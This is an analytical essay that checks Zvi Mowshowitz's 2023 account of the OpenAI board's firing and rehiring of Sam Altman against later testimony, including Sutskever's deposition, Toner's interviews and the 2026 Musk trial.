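# Zvi Mowshowitz's live account of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis, checked against later evidence

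## The firing, the three posts and the evidence that came later

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday Altman had his job back, and all but one of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about artificial intelligence, published three posts in November and December 2023 in which he tried to explain what had happened. Since then several of the people involved have talked to reporters or testified under oath.

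Later evidence supports Mowshowitz's central explanation that the directors fired Altman because they had stopped trusting what he told them. His claim that Altman started the fight now looks weaker, because Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who fired Altman, has testified that he had been considering removing him for at least a year. The new board did not become the check on Altman that Mowshowitz hoped for in 2023.

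### Who could fire whom

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, but the charity's board stayed in charge. The board could hire and fire the chief executive and choose new directors. Its duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to shareholders. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI warned its investors that it had no obligation ever to make a profit.

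That is a great deal of power on paper, but Mowshowitz pointed out during the crisis that in practice the directors could do little except fire the chief executive or leave him alone. A chief executive who understands this can arrange matters so that firing him would do damage.

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Altman, Sutskever (the chief scientist) and Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had had nine members until Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority was four votes, so the independent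 directors needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman.

### Six days in November

Times are Eastern unless marked otherwise.

- Thursday 16 November: in the evening the board told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, what it was about to do.
- Friday 17 November: the four directors fired Altman on a video call that left out Brockman, removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft had one minute's notice. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.
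- Saturday 18 November: investors and employees pressed the directors to resign and bring Altman back. A 5pm Pacific deadline came and went. At some point that weekend the directors also held a short discussion with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival company, about a merger, as Sutskever later testified.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman came to OpenAI's offices on a visitor's pass to negotiate. Another deadline passed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.
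- Monday 20 November: at 2:53am Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. At 8:15am Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He also signed a letter, with Murati's name at the top, in which employees told the board to resign and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft.
- The night of Tuesday 21 to Wednesday 22 November: the two sides agreed in principle that Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. The new board would have Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, in the chair, with the economist Larry Summers and, from the old board, D'Angelo. Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct, which the law firm WilmerHale finished in March 2024.

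### What the posts set out to do

Mowshowitz published *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023) on the Monday after the firing, while the outcome was still undecided. He meant it as a compilation. "We should not pretend that we know more than we do," he wrote, and most of the post lists public statements, press reports and social media messages, along with the full text of the employees' letter. He also gave some opinions, calling the removal "massively botched" whatever the reasons behind it and describing Altman as very good at fights for corporate control. He concluded that, based on what anyone knew then, the story had no villains.

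Two days later Mowshowitz was much less even-handed. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, published on 22 November, he tried to explain the firing. In his account, Altman's attempt to remove Toner forced the other directors to choose. His main new evidence was a single New York Times report, which quoted an email in which Altman said he had reprimanded Toner over an academic paper. According to the Times, senior leaders at OpenAI had then discussed whether she should leave the board. Mowshowitz also drew on earlier press reports, including those of Altman's attempt to raise tens of billions of dollars in the Gulf for a chip company and OpenAI's lobbying against parts of the EU's AI Act.

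Mowshowitz became more confident over the course of the post, although the evidence had not changed. Near the top, he stressed that nobody knew what had motivated the board, and that Altman's move had "likely played a part". Further down, he wrote without qualification that the board fired Altman "in response" to a bid for control.

*OpenAI: Leaks Confirm the Story*, from December, is a commentary on four news stories. The New York Times and Time both reported that Altman had misrepresented one director's view of Toner to another. The Washington Post reported that a few senior leaders had complained to the board about Altman that autumn. Business Insider quoted employees who called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff, and Mowshowitz countered with a rebuttal from an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon. Stories like these can't confirm as much as the title claims. They relied heavily on unnamed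 sources, and very few people knew what had happened in the boardroom, so two publications that agree may have had the same source.

Mowshowitz wrote in December that *The Battle of the Board* "remains the definitive synthesis of events" and that the new details did not change its central story. In March 2025, after the reporter Keach Hagey published a long reconstruction in the Wall Street Journal, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux* (2025) that most of the important open questions now had definite answers and that "the story I put together has been confirmed". He added that anonymous sources had told him the same.

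That verdict is too generous, because the story that later reporting confirmed had kept growing after 22 November. In the 2025 post, Mowshowitz recalled having concluded, when he first pieced events together, that Altman lied to directors about what other directors had said. *The Battle of the Board* does not make that claim. It accuses Altman of using a trivial paper, in a possibly manufactured quarrel, to push Toner out. The alleged lie entered the story in December, through reports in the Times and Time. Mowshowitz also called the board's reliance on Murati's support "the big new fact" in Hagey's article, and by his reading she was a key source for many of the complaints. He had not anticipated this in any of the three posts.

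### Checking the list of facts

Mowshowitz compiled *Facts from a Weekend* alone over a weekend, and most of its entries are still accurate three years later. His accounts of the four directors, the call without Brockman, the wording of the announcement, Shear's appointment, Nadella's offer and Sutskever's change of heart are all correct. He was also careful to describe the rumours of a secret technical breakthrough as speculation with no concrete evidence.

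Mowshowitz's time for the firing, 3:28pm, is slightly late. Altman's call with the directors took place at about noon in California, which is 3pm Eastern, and the public announcement came roughly half an hour later, so 3:28pm fits the announcement. The difference doesn't affect the argument, but a chronology based on the list would need the earlier time for the firing.

Mowshowitz's count of signatures on the employees' letter went out of date almost immediately. He reported that 505 of 770 employees had signed, about two thirds of the company, and noted later claims of about 650. The final figure was 745, nearly the whole company. The difference matters a good deal for judging how many options the directors had left.

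The "zero equity" entry most needs a caveat. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI could say a majority of its directors had no stake in the company "due to Sam Altman having zero equity". D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Altman made four of six directors; without Altman, it was only three of six. Altman did not own OpenAI shares directly, so the phrase is right in the narrow sense. But he had taken personal ownership of OpenAI's investment fund for start-ups without telling the board, as Mowshowitz noted in 2025 when he went through Hagey's findings. Altman said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. He also had a small indirect interest in OpenAI through a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Neither holding amounts to a founder's stake, but they mean that the board's independent majority depended on Altman, whose finances the other directors did not fully know.

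Another entry is accurate but misleading. Mowshowitz listed Murati as the only other person known to have had advance word, on the Thursday night. A reader would assume she was uninvolved until the board briefed her at the last minute. But Sutskever told the court in 2026 that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). No outsider could have known this on 20 November.

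### How far to trust the later evidence

Toner spoke first, in interviews in May 2024. She said that Altman had kept the board in the dark about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of the start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. She was in a position to know, but she was also the director Altman had tried to remove and one of those who fired him, so she had strong reason to want the decision to look justified. Fortune (2026) reported that she gave much the same account by video two years later at the trial of Musk v. Altman, where she described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause behind it. Being under oath gave her more reason to tell the truth, but her testimony was not independent confirmation of what she had said in the interviews.

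Hagey's March 2025 article is more detailed than any earlier account, and much of the detail comes from unnamed sources. Mowshowitz guessed from its content and timing that Murati was one of them. Lawyers later read two sentences from the article to Sutskever, who said he had never spoken to Hagey, so his answers provide a small independent check. He agreed that he had been waiting until the board's membership would allow Altman's removal. He disagreed that he had expected employees to cheer, and said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Two sentences are a small sample, but they suggest that the article is reliable about events and less reliable about what people were thinking.

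Those questions came up in Sutskever's deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) on 1 October 2025. It is the best single source on the firing, since it gives a participant's own words under oath and under questioning from opposing sides. But it has gaps, because Sutskever answered only what the lawyers chose to ask, and his own lawyer stopped him from saying what his OpenAI shares were worth. He did say that he still held a stake, that its value had risen since he left the company, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. If those interests influenced him at all, they gave him a reason to protect OpenAI, which makes his damaging answers about Altman somewhat easier to believe.

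The larger weakness is that much of what Sutskever told the independent directors in a 52-page memo came from Murati, and he had not checked it with the other people concerned. The directors may therefore have been honest but relied on complaints that nobody had tested. Mowshowitz left out at least this possibility in 2025, when he asked readers to decide whether the directors had a duty to fire Altman or were lying about what happened.

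News reports of the trial also need some care. Reuters reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had been *considering* Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it had not seemed feasible. He said he collected screenshots only after the independent directors asked for them. Where the two accounts differ, the transcript is safer to rely on.

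The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit settled none of this. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity's purpose and enriched themselves. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). They answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

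The result cannot be a judgment on Altman's character, though some of his defenders and critics have read it as one. Even a full ruling for either side would have been about what OpenAI's founders owed to a charity and its donors. Whether Altman misled his directors in 2023 came up only as evidence.

WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that one of Musk's lawyers said Musk planned to appeal, and Musk said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026) reported on the day of the verdict that a second phase of the trial, on Musk's antitrust claims, remained possible. No report of an appeal ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

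## Did Altman start the fight?

On 22 November 2023, hours after the two sides agreed on Altman's return, Mowshowitz wrote that the crisis was a fight for control of OpenAI and that "Altman started it". He said Altman had tried to push Toner off the board over an academic paper, which probably forced the other directors to act. Most of the events he described happened, but probably in a different order. According to Toner, the directors were already discussing whether to fire Altman when he tried to remove her, and Sutskever had been considering it for much longer.

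### From a paper to a firing

In October 2023 Toner published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper is about costly signals, actions that make a promise believable because anyone who didn't mean it would lose by taking them. One example compared OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until a rival released something similar. Toner and her co-authors credited Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Mowshowitz could not remember seeing the paper when it came out, and called it a trifle.

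Altman took the paper more seriously. In the email the New York Times quoted, he told colleagues that it was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work, though she later apologised to the board for not foreseeing how people might read it. Senior leaders then discussed removing her, and one person involved said Sutskever was among them.

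The evidence reported by 22 November went no further, and Mowshowitz inferred the rest. He doubted that Altman thought the paper carried much weight, and suspected that the quarrel was a pretext. He reasoned that with Toner gone, Altman would "presumably" have reshaped the rest of the board, so the other directors had to fire him or let him take control. Each step is plausible, and Mowshowitz marked some of them as guesses. But the Times had not reported that the quarrel caused the firing. A reader on LessWrong, a forum that also carries Mowshowitz's posts, objected that the newspaper had only implied this and that his whole account depended on the implication being true.

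Sutskever's deposition weakens the pretext theory. He called Toner's paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had also discussed her departure with Altman and supported it at least at one point. So a director who wanted Altman gone shared his complaint about the paper. Altman did not have to invent the objection, though he may still have exaggerated the harm.

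### Counting the votes

One seat mattered so much because the board was small and nearly deadlocked. If a simple majority was enough, the numbers were these:

| Directors | Votes needed | Who had them |
|---|---|---|
| Nine, before the departures of 2023 | 5 | The four who later fired Altman were one short |
| Six, in November 2023 | 4 | The same four had exactly enough |
| Five, if Toner had left | 3 | Whichever pair Sutskever joined: Altman and Brockman, or D'Angelo and McCauley |

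The pseudonymous writer Gwern explained the last row in a comment that the programmer Willison (2023) copied to his blog on the day of Mowshowitz's post. Gwern argued that without Toner, Altman would have had a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint one friendly director after another until he permanently controlled the only body that oversaw him. Gwern thought everyone on the board understood this, and that this was why they had never agreed on new directors.

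That majority depended on Sutskever, whom Altman had misjudged. Removing Toner against her will also required four of the board's six votes. Even with Sutskever's support, Altman and Brockman had only three, so Altman had to win over D'Angelo or McCauley, or get Toner to resign.

The departures fit poorly with another claim in the 2023 post, that Altman sought "full personal control" of OpenAI from the beginning. In his 2025 post, Mowshowitz counted five of the original nine directors as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever. Altman let three of the five leave without replacing them, which Mowshowitz attributed to "a truly epic level of incompetence". It is at least as likely that Altman was not counting loyal votes on the board until the autumn of 2023.

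The public documents mostly support the assumption of a simple majority. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes bylaws from January 2016 under which directors elected and removed one another by majority vote, with or without cause. Firing the chief executive was a separate act that required either a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice to every director, or the written consent of all directors. Removing a director needed no notice, so four directors who wanted to surprise Altman could first vote him and Brockman off the board and then fire him by their own unanimous written consent.

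Those may not have been the exact rules in 2023. The 2016 bylaws capped the board at seven, and The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* counts eight directors by 2019, so OpenAI had presumably amended them. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of expert analysis from the Musk trial, says the rule was a simple majority of the nonprofit board until October 2025. The source is thin, but a majority rule fits the outcome, since four votes out of six removed Altman.

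### What Altman said about McCauley

Altman's need for a fourth vote may explain the accusation that he misled other directors, which Mowshowitz later treated as the worst of all. In December 2023 the New York Times reported that Altman had called other directors and told them McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". Time reported much the same story without the names, citing two people familiar with the discussions. The New Yorker had already reported that directors compared notes after Altman approached them one by one, and that some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting Toner's removal.

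Toner repeated the charge on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that after the paper came out Altman "started lying to other board members" to get her off the board. In 2025 Hagey identified Sutskever as the director who heard the claim about McCauley. If he believed it, he would have counted four votes against Toner, from Altman, Brockman, McCauley and himself.

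OpenAI disputed this from the start. A spokeswoman told the Times that the directors' account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations". A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker that he admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed, but denied trying to manipulate the board. At the 2026 trial, Altman also said he disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

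Both sides agree that Altman tried to remove Toner, but they disagree about what he said while doing it. The accusation has stayed consistent for years, but its known sources are the directors who fired him, and the others seem to have been close to the board. McCauley knew what she had told Altman, but only the other person on the call heard what he said about her. Sutskever testified that he remembered discussing Toner's removal with Altman but not the specifics.

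The directors' version is still more likely, because several of them compared notes at the time and McCauley's denial was unequivocal. Mowshowitz recognized the remaining uncertainty in December 2023, when he wrote that Altman had either lied or chosen technically true words that left a false impression. Even so, he listed the attempt to remove Toner "via deception" among the facts that the new reports had confirmed.

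### Which came first

Even if Altman did say it, Toner's account implies that his campaign against her did not start the fight. On the podcast, she said the lying happened in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". By her account, it gave them a further reason to do so.

The talks may even be older than the paper. In Mowshowitz's notes on the podcast, Toner says the directors had been considering the firing for over a month, which would mean they began before mid-October. Time dated the paper to late October. Neither date is exact enough to settle the point, but together they make it unlikely that the paper was the starting point.

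Toner has an interest in this chronology, because the firing looks more like oversight and less like a fight over seats if the directors were already considering it before Altman tried to remove her. But Time published the same order of events in December 2023, five months before her interview. It reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that the Toner episode "did not spur the board's decision" and was one of several incidents that had destroyed the directors' trust. Mowshowitz quoted the sentence just before that one, about the false statement, as support for his account, but his commentary on the article leaves out the sentence that contradicts it.

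The Washington Post gave another trigger. It reported that the directors were already debating whether they could hold Altman accountable when complaints from senior leaders prompted a review of his conduct, and that those complaints were a major factor in the firing. Mowshowitz discussed that article and concluded that the complaints had helped to justify the decision "on the margin".

### Sutskever's year

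*The Battle of the Board* treats Sutskever as the swing vote. The independent directors want a more cautious company, and Altman is confident that Sutskever won't turn on him. The crucial sentence begins "If Ilya was willing to cooperate". In this account, the motive came from the independent directors, who needed only Sutskever's agreement.

Sutskever's testimony nearly reverses the roles. Reuters reported that he confirmed at the trial that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, which means he had begun by November 2022, about eleven months before Toner's paper. He said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a rapid series of departures had produced one, though he could not remember exactly who had left. If a simple majority was enough, the four directors who fired Altman had the votes as soon as the board shrank to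 seven.

Toner's testimony supports this. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, she told the court that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever reaching out to confide his concerns. Sutskever said he had given the independent directors his opinion of Altman before he sent them his memo. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination."

Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year, but that does not show that he started the fight, and it is not certain that he made the first approach. In March 2024 his lawyer denied to the Times that he had gone to the board about Altman, and Sutskever later testified that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for the memo. Those directors also had their own grievances. Toner said on the podcast that the board had been trying to improve the way it got information about the company before that autumn.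 Still, Sutskever did much more than supply a vote the other directors needed.

Mowshowitz had a chance to notice this in December 2023. The Times reported that in October Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, and that Sutskever had then told several directors he might quit, which they took as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. Sutskever's lawyer called the report of a threat to quit "categorically false". Mowshowitz saw that, if the story was right, Sutskever had supported the firing for some time, which made the board's haste even stranger. "I don't get it," he wrote. But he left his central story unchanged and did not reconsider Sutskever's role in it.

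Altman's campaign might explain the haste, because the four directors needed all four of their votes and he was trying to remove one of them. This is probably the best argument for Mowshowitz's more cautious wording, that a power move by Altman "likely played a part in forcing the board's hand". But when a lawyer asked Sutskever why the process was rushed, he said the board was inexperienced. Time's sources said the directors rushed because they feared Altman would find out and start gathering support.

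"Forcing" is also too strong, because firing Altman was not the only way to protect Toner's seat. Another LessWrong reader asked why the directors had not filled the empty seats with people sympathetic to them. Under the 2016 bylaws, the four votes that removed Altman could also have elected new directors, as long as the board had room for them. One reply was that Altman would have taken this as a vote of no confidence and fought back anyway. That may be right, but directors who only wanted to stop a takeover would still have had good reason to try adding directors. These directors removed Altman instead, as one would expect if they had already decided they could not work with him.

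### The Reddit comparison

Mowshowitz supported the idea that the quarrel over Toner was a pretext by saying that Altman had once manufactured a crisis at Reddit to make other people give up control. One reader asked for a link, having found only that Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, had praised Altman's value to the company's board.

The story almost certainly comes from a 2015 comment by Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, in a Reddit thread about long cons. Wong described a plot in which Altman and Reddit's founders won the company back from its owner, the publisher Condé Nast, by engineering a series of leadership crises. He ended by saying he was just kidding. A story that its own author presented as a joke is not evidence of a tactic, although it follows the outline of real events and some people have read it as a confession. Mowshowitz used it twice without mentioning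 that Wong had called it a joke, first as a precedent for the move against Toner and then among the reasons the board had to distrust Altman.

Mowshowitz could still defend "Altman started it" in a looser sense, by arguing that the conflict began when Altman started misleading his directors, years before anyone thought of firing him. That view is reasonable if the complaints against Altman were true, but it has little to do with Toner's paper or her board seat.

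In 2023, one commenter praised Mowshowitz for generally separating what people had observed from what he inferred, except in his claim that Altman started the fight. "We don't know who started it," the commenter wrote, adding that most of the major players might not know either. That was a good guess, because in late October Altman was canvassing directors against Toner, apparently unaware that they were discussing his own removal. One of the people whose support he was counting on had been considering removing him for a year.

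## Was it about safety or about honesty?

The four directors fired Altman mainly because they had stopped believing him. Safety was part of the dispute, because they accuse him of misreporting safety checks on new models, among other things, but there is little evidence that they removed him for building AI too fast. Mowshowitz gave both explanations in his 2023 posts, but by 2025 he remembered having rejected the one about speed.

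### What Mowshowitz wrote, and what he remembered

In *Facts from a Weekend*, Mowshowitz wrote that "we do know the board felt Altman was moving too quickly", with too little concern for safety and too much attention to consumer products and new companies. He added that the crisis was "not a pure 'doomer vs. accelerationist' story", that is, not simply a fight between people who expect AI to end in catastrophe and people who want to build it as fast as possible. Altman had told Congress that he took the danger to humanity's survival seriously, and OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4.

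Mowshowitz also quoted Emmett Shear, who had asked about the board's reasons before agreeing to replace Altman. Shear wrote that the directors did not remove him "over any specific disagreement on safety". Both entries can be true, since a board can think its chief executive reckless and still fire him for something else. In that case, the worry about speed doesn't explain the firing, though many readers that Monday would have assumed it did. Willison (2023) linked the same day to a report by the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, which he thought strongly supported the theory that OpenAI had split over commercial speed and cautious research.

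In *The Battle of the Board*, two days later, Mowshowitz wrote that the independent directors wanted a more cautious company that would not feed a race with other laboratories. He also guessed that the board had "many small data points saying it could not trust Altman" and no single decisive one. He argued that this would explain the board's silence, because people who hear ten examples tend to judge the case by the weakest.

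This was probably the best guess in the three posts. Toner described the same problem six months later. Fortune quoted her as saying that Altman had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, until after years of this all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. They had read Sutskever's memo and private notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. According to the extracts Mowshowitz printed in *OpenAI #16* (2026), Farrow and Marantz found no "smoking gun" in either.

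Mowshowitz's later summaries reject the safety explanation much more firmly. In March 2025 he wrote that he had concluded it was "a false narrative", spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone worried about AI. Many of those allies blamed effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and has many members who worry about risks from AI. In November 2025, after Sutskever's deposition became public, Mowshowitz wrote that the attempt to fire Altman was "mostly not a fight over AI safety" and concerned "ordinary business issues", and that he had said so "at the time".

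Mowshowitz did not say that in any of the three posts. He came closest when he quoted Shear and when he guessed at the many small reasons for distrust. But he also listed the worry about speed as a known fact, and several of the reasons he suggested on 22 November were about safety or the nonprofit's mission. He objected to OpenAI's price cuts partly because they fuelled the AI boom, and to its lobbying in Europe because he thought it incompatible with the company's charter. At the time he called the crisis a fight over the direction of OpenAI, with the control of AGI at stake, so "ordinary business issues" is an odd label for it. The safety explanation also did not come only from Altman's side, because Mowshowitz helped to spread it.

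The later view does fit the evidence better than the one he published in 2023, as the separate complaints against Altman show.

### The complaints, one by one

Withholding information from a board is different from telling it something false. After Toner's podcast interview in May 2024, Mowshowitz asked for clarification on this point and reported that Altman had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT or his ownership of the start-up fund, but had not lied about either. The other complaints can be sorted the same way.

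| Subject | Who reported it | What Altman is accused of |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Toner, May 2024; Hagey, March 2025 | Not telling the board beforehand |
| OpenAI's start-up fund | Toner, May 2024; Hagey, March 2025 | Not telling the board that he owned it |
| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | Hagey, March 2025; Farrow, 2026 | Telling the board that all had safety approval |
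| Test of GPT-4 in India | Hagey, March 2025; the New Yorker, April 2026 | Not telling the board that it lacked safety approval |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Sutskever's memo, 2023; Hagey, March 2025 | Telling Murati that lawyers had waived the safety review |
| Treatment of executives | Washington Post, December 2023; Toner, May 2024; Hagey, March 2025 | Undermining them and making conflicting promises |

Toner said the directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. That sounds worse now than it was, because OpenAI expected little from the launch. Mowshowitz thought that, on its own, it was a serious failure of process and not much more. Altman's conduct over the OpenAI Startup Fund is harder to excuse, because Toner said he had claimed to be an independent director while he owned the fund.

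The complaint about GPT-4 is the most serious in the table. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board was supposed to approve releases of such models. In Hagey's account, as Mowshowitz summarised it, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements, but Toner found that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar account from Farrow, who dated the episode to late 2022. He wrote that Toner asked for the paperwork and found that "the most controversial features" had no approval. So this was a specific false statement to the board about a safety procedure, and a director checked it against documents. Neither account establishes that Altman knew the statement was false when he made it.

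According to the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz reproduced, McCauley was leaving a board meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said on the record that the matter was "kind of completely ignored". The accounts agree that the directors didn't hear about the release from Altman, but they differ on who was to blame for it. In Mowshowitz's digest of Hagey, Altman allowed Microsoft to go ahead, while the New Yorker passage mentions only Microsoft's role.

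Altman allegedly told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4, didn't need to go before the joint safety board. Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, denied having said so. Mowshowitz thought that skipping the review "was not crazy" but that lying about a lawyer's opinion was unacceptable. If Altman did lie to Murati, the directors had good reason to worry about how he ran the company. The incident is weaker support for their public charge, which was about his candour with the board.

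The management complaints have the least to do with safety. Toner said that in October 2023 two executives told the directors they couldn't trust Altman. They called the atmosphere toxic, used the phrase "psychological abuse" and brought documents and screenshots. According to Hagey, Brockman reported to Murati but went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she complained, Altman brought the head of human resources to his private meetings with her until she agreed not to take her feedback to the board. Altman had also promised both Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research. By Hagey's account, that was when Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman.

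None of these complaints depends on a view about how fast anyone should build AI. Even a director who wanted OpenAI to move as fast as possible could object to being told that a review had happened when it hadn't. Nearly all the evidence for the firing concerns honesty rather than OpenAI's pace, so WilmerHale's later finding that concern about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the decision is compatible with almost everything Toner has said.

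### How Sutskever made his case

The longest statement of the complaints is the 52-page memo that Sutskever prepared at the independent directors' request. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

At his deposition he said he had sent it as an email that disappears after reading, because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". He also wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

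Most of the screenshots in the Altman memo, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. So did many of the stories. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever went through them in turn:

- He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap.
- He wrote that Altman had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic. Murati told him this too.
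- He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. He did not know whether the model had in fact gone through the safety review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.
- Murati's complaint that Altman had retaliated against her involved meetings that Diane Yoon had attended. He had not spoken to Yoon.

He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain people, including the researcher Bob McGrew, but he didn't know whether anyone had. When asked why he hadn't approached them himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

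Some of the charges also look weaker when Sutskever explains them. As one example of lying, the memo said Altman had told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. A manager who avoids hard conversations might do that without intending to deceive, although the effect on the two men could be just as bad. Sutskever's complaint in another passage is about indecision, since he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demand to run all research and have Brockman fired.

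Sutskever has not taken any of it back. When the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now regarded secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". The directors needed to investigate before they fired anyone. They had several weeks to speak to Kwon or Lightcap, though they feared that Altman would hear of any enquiry.

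### How many witnesses are there?

By 2026 the story about GPT-4 Turbo had appeared in Sutskever's memo, Hagey's article and Sutskever's deposition, but these weren't three independent confirmations. Sutskever got the story and the screenshots from Murati, and in the deposition he was testifying about his own memo. Hagey's article describes the same material, and Mowshowitz presumed that Murati was also one of Hagey's sources. Hagey adapted the article from her biography of Altman, so the book isn't a separate source. The screenshots are better evidence than memory because they preserve what people wrote at the time, but Murati chose which ones to pass on.

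Toner's interview raises the same difficulty. She did not name the two executives who came to the board in October 2023, but Sutskever and Murati fit her description, including her remark that the two had since tried to walk back what they said. Commenting on the interview, Mowshowitz counted the testimony of "two executives plus all the board members" other than Altman and Brockman. If Sutskever was one of the executives, Mowshowitz counted him twice. The three independent directors had also heard much of their evidence from Sutskever and Murati.

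The story about Altman's departure from Y Combinator shows how a claim can seem better supported as more people repeat it. It passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever to the directors, and in May 2024 Toner said publicly that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, replied that he had only asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Toner may well have had other sources, but if she was repeating what she had read in a memo, her statement is not independent evidence for the claim.

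Some of the evidence came from other sources. Toner checked the GPT-4 approvals herself. An employee, not Murati or Sutskever as far as anyone has reported, told McCauley about India, and Hilton has spoken about it under his own name. Amodei's notes concern events before he left in 2020. According to one of them, he found that Microsoft's contract let it block OpenAI from merging with another company, which would severely weaken the promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a safety-minded rival close to AGI. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman told the New Yorker he didn't remember this. Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors and has good reason to think badly of Altman, but he can't have got his complaint from Murati's 2023 screenshots.

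Farrow and Marantz also interviewed the most people. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview about their article, they said they had spoken to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and Farrow said a majority found they could not rely on what Altman told them. Their examples ranged from safety requirements to a claim of being a champion table tennis player, which Altman said was probably a joke. People who know one another are not independent witnesses, since a reputation for lying can spread through an office. Still, such broad agreement would be surprising if the whole case against Altman had started with two unhappy executives in 2023.

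Altman has answered differently depending on the accusation. At the 2026 trial, he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest. He was less categorical with Farrow and Marantz. Farrow said Altman talked about being a people pleaser and about having changed, and Farrow leaned towards that explanation over Altman being a calculating schemer. According to people on a call after the firing, when the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, he told them, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying it.

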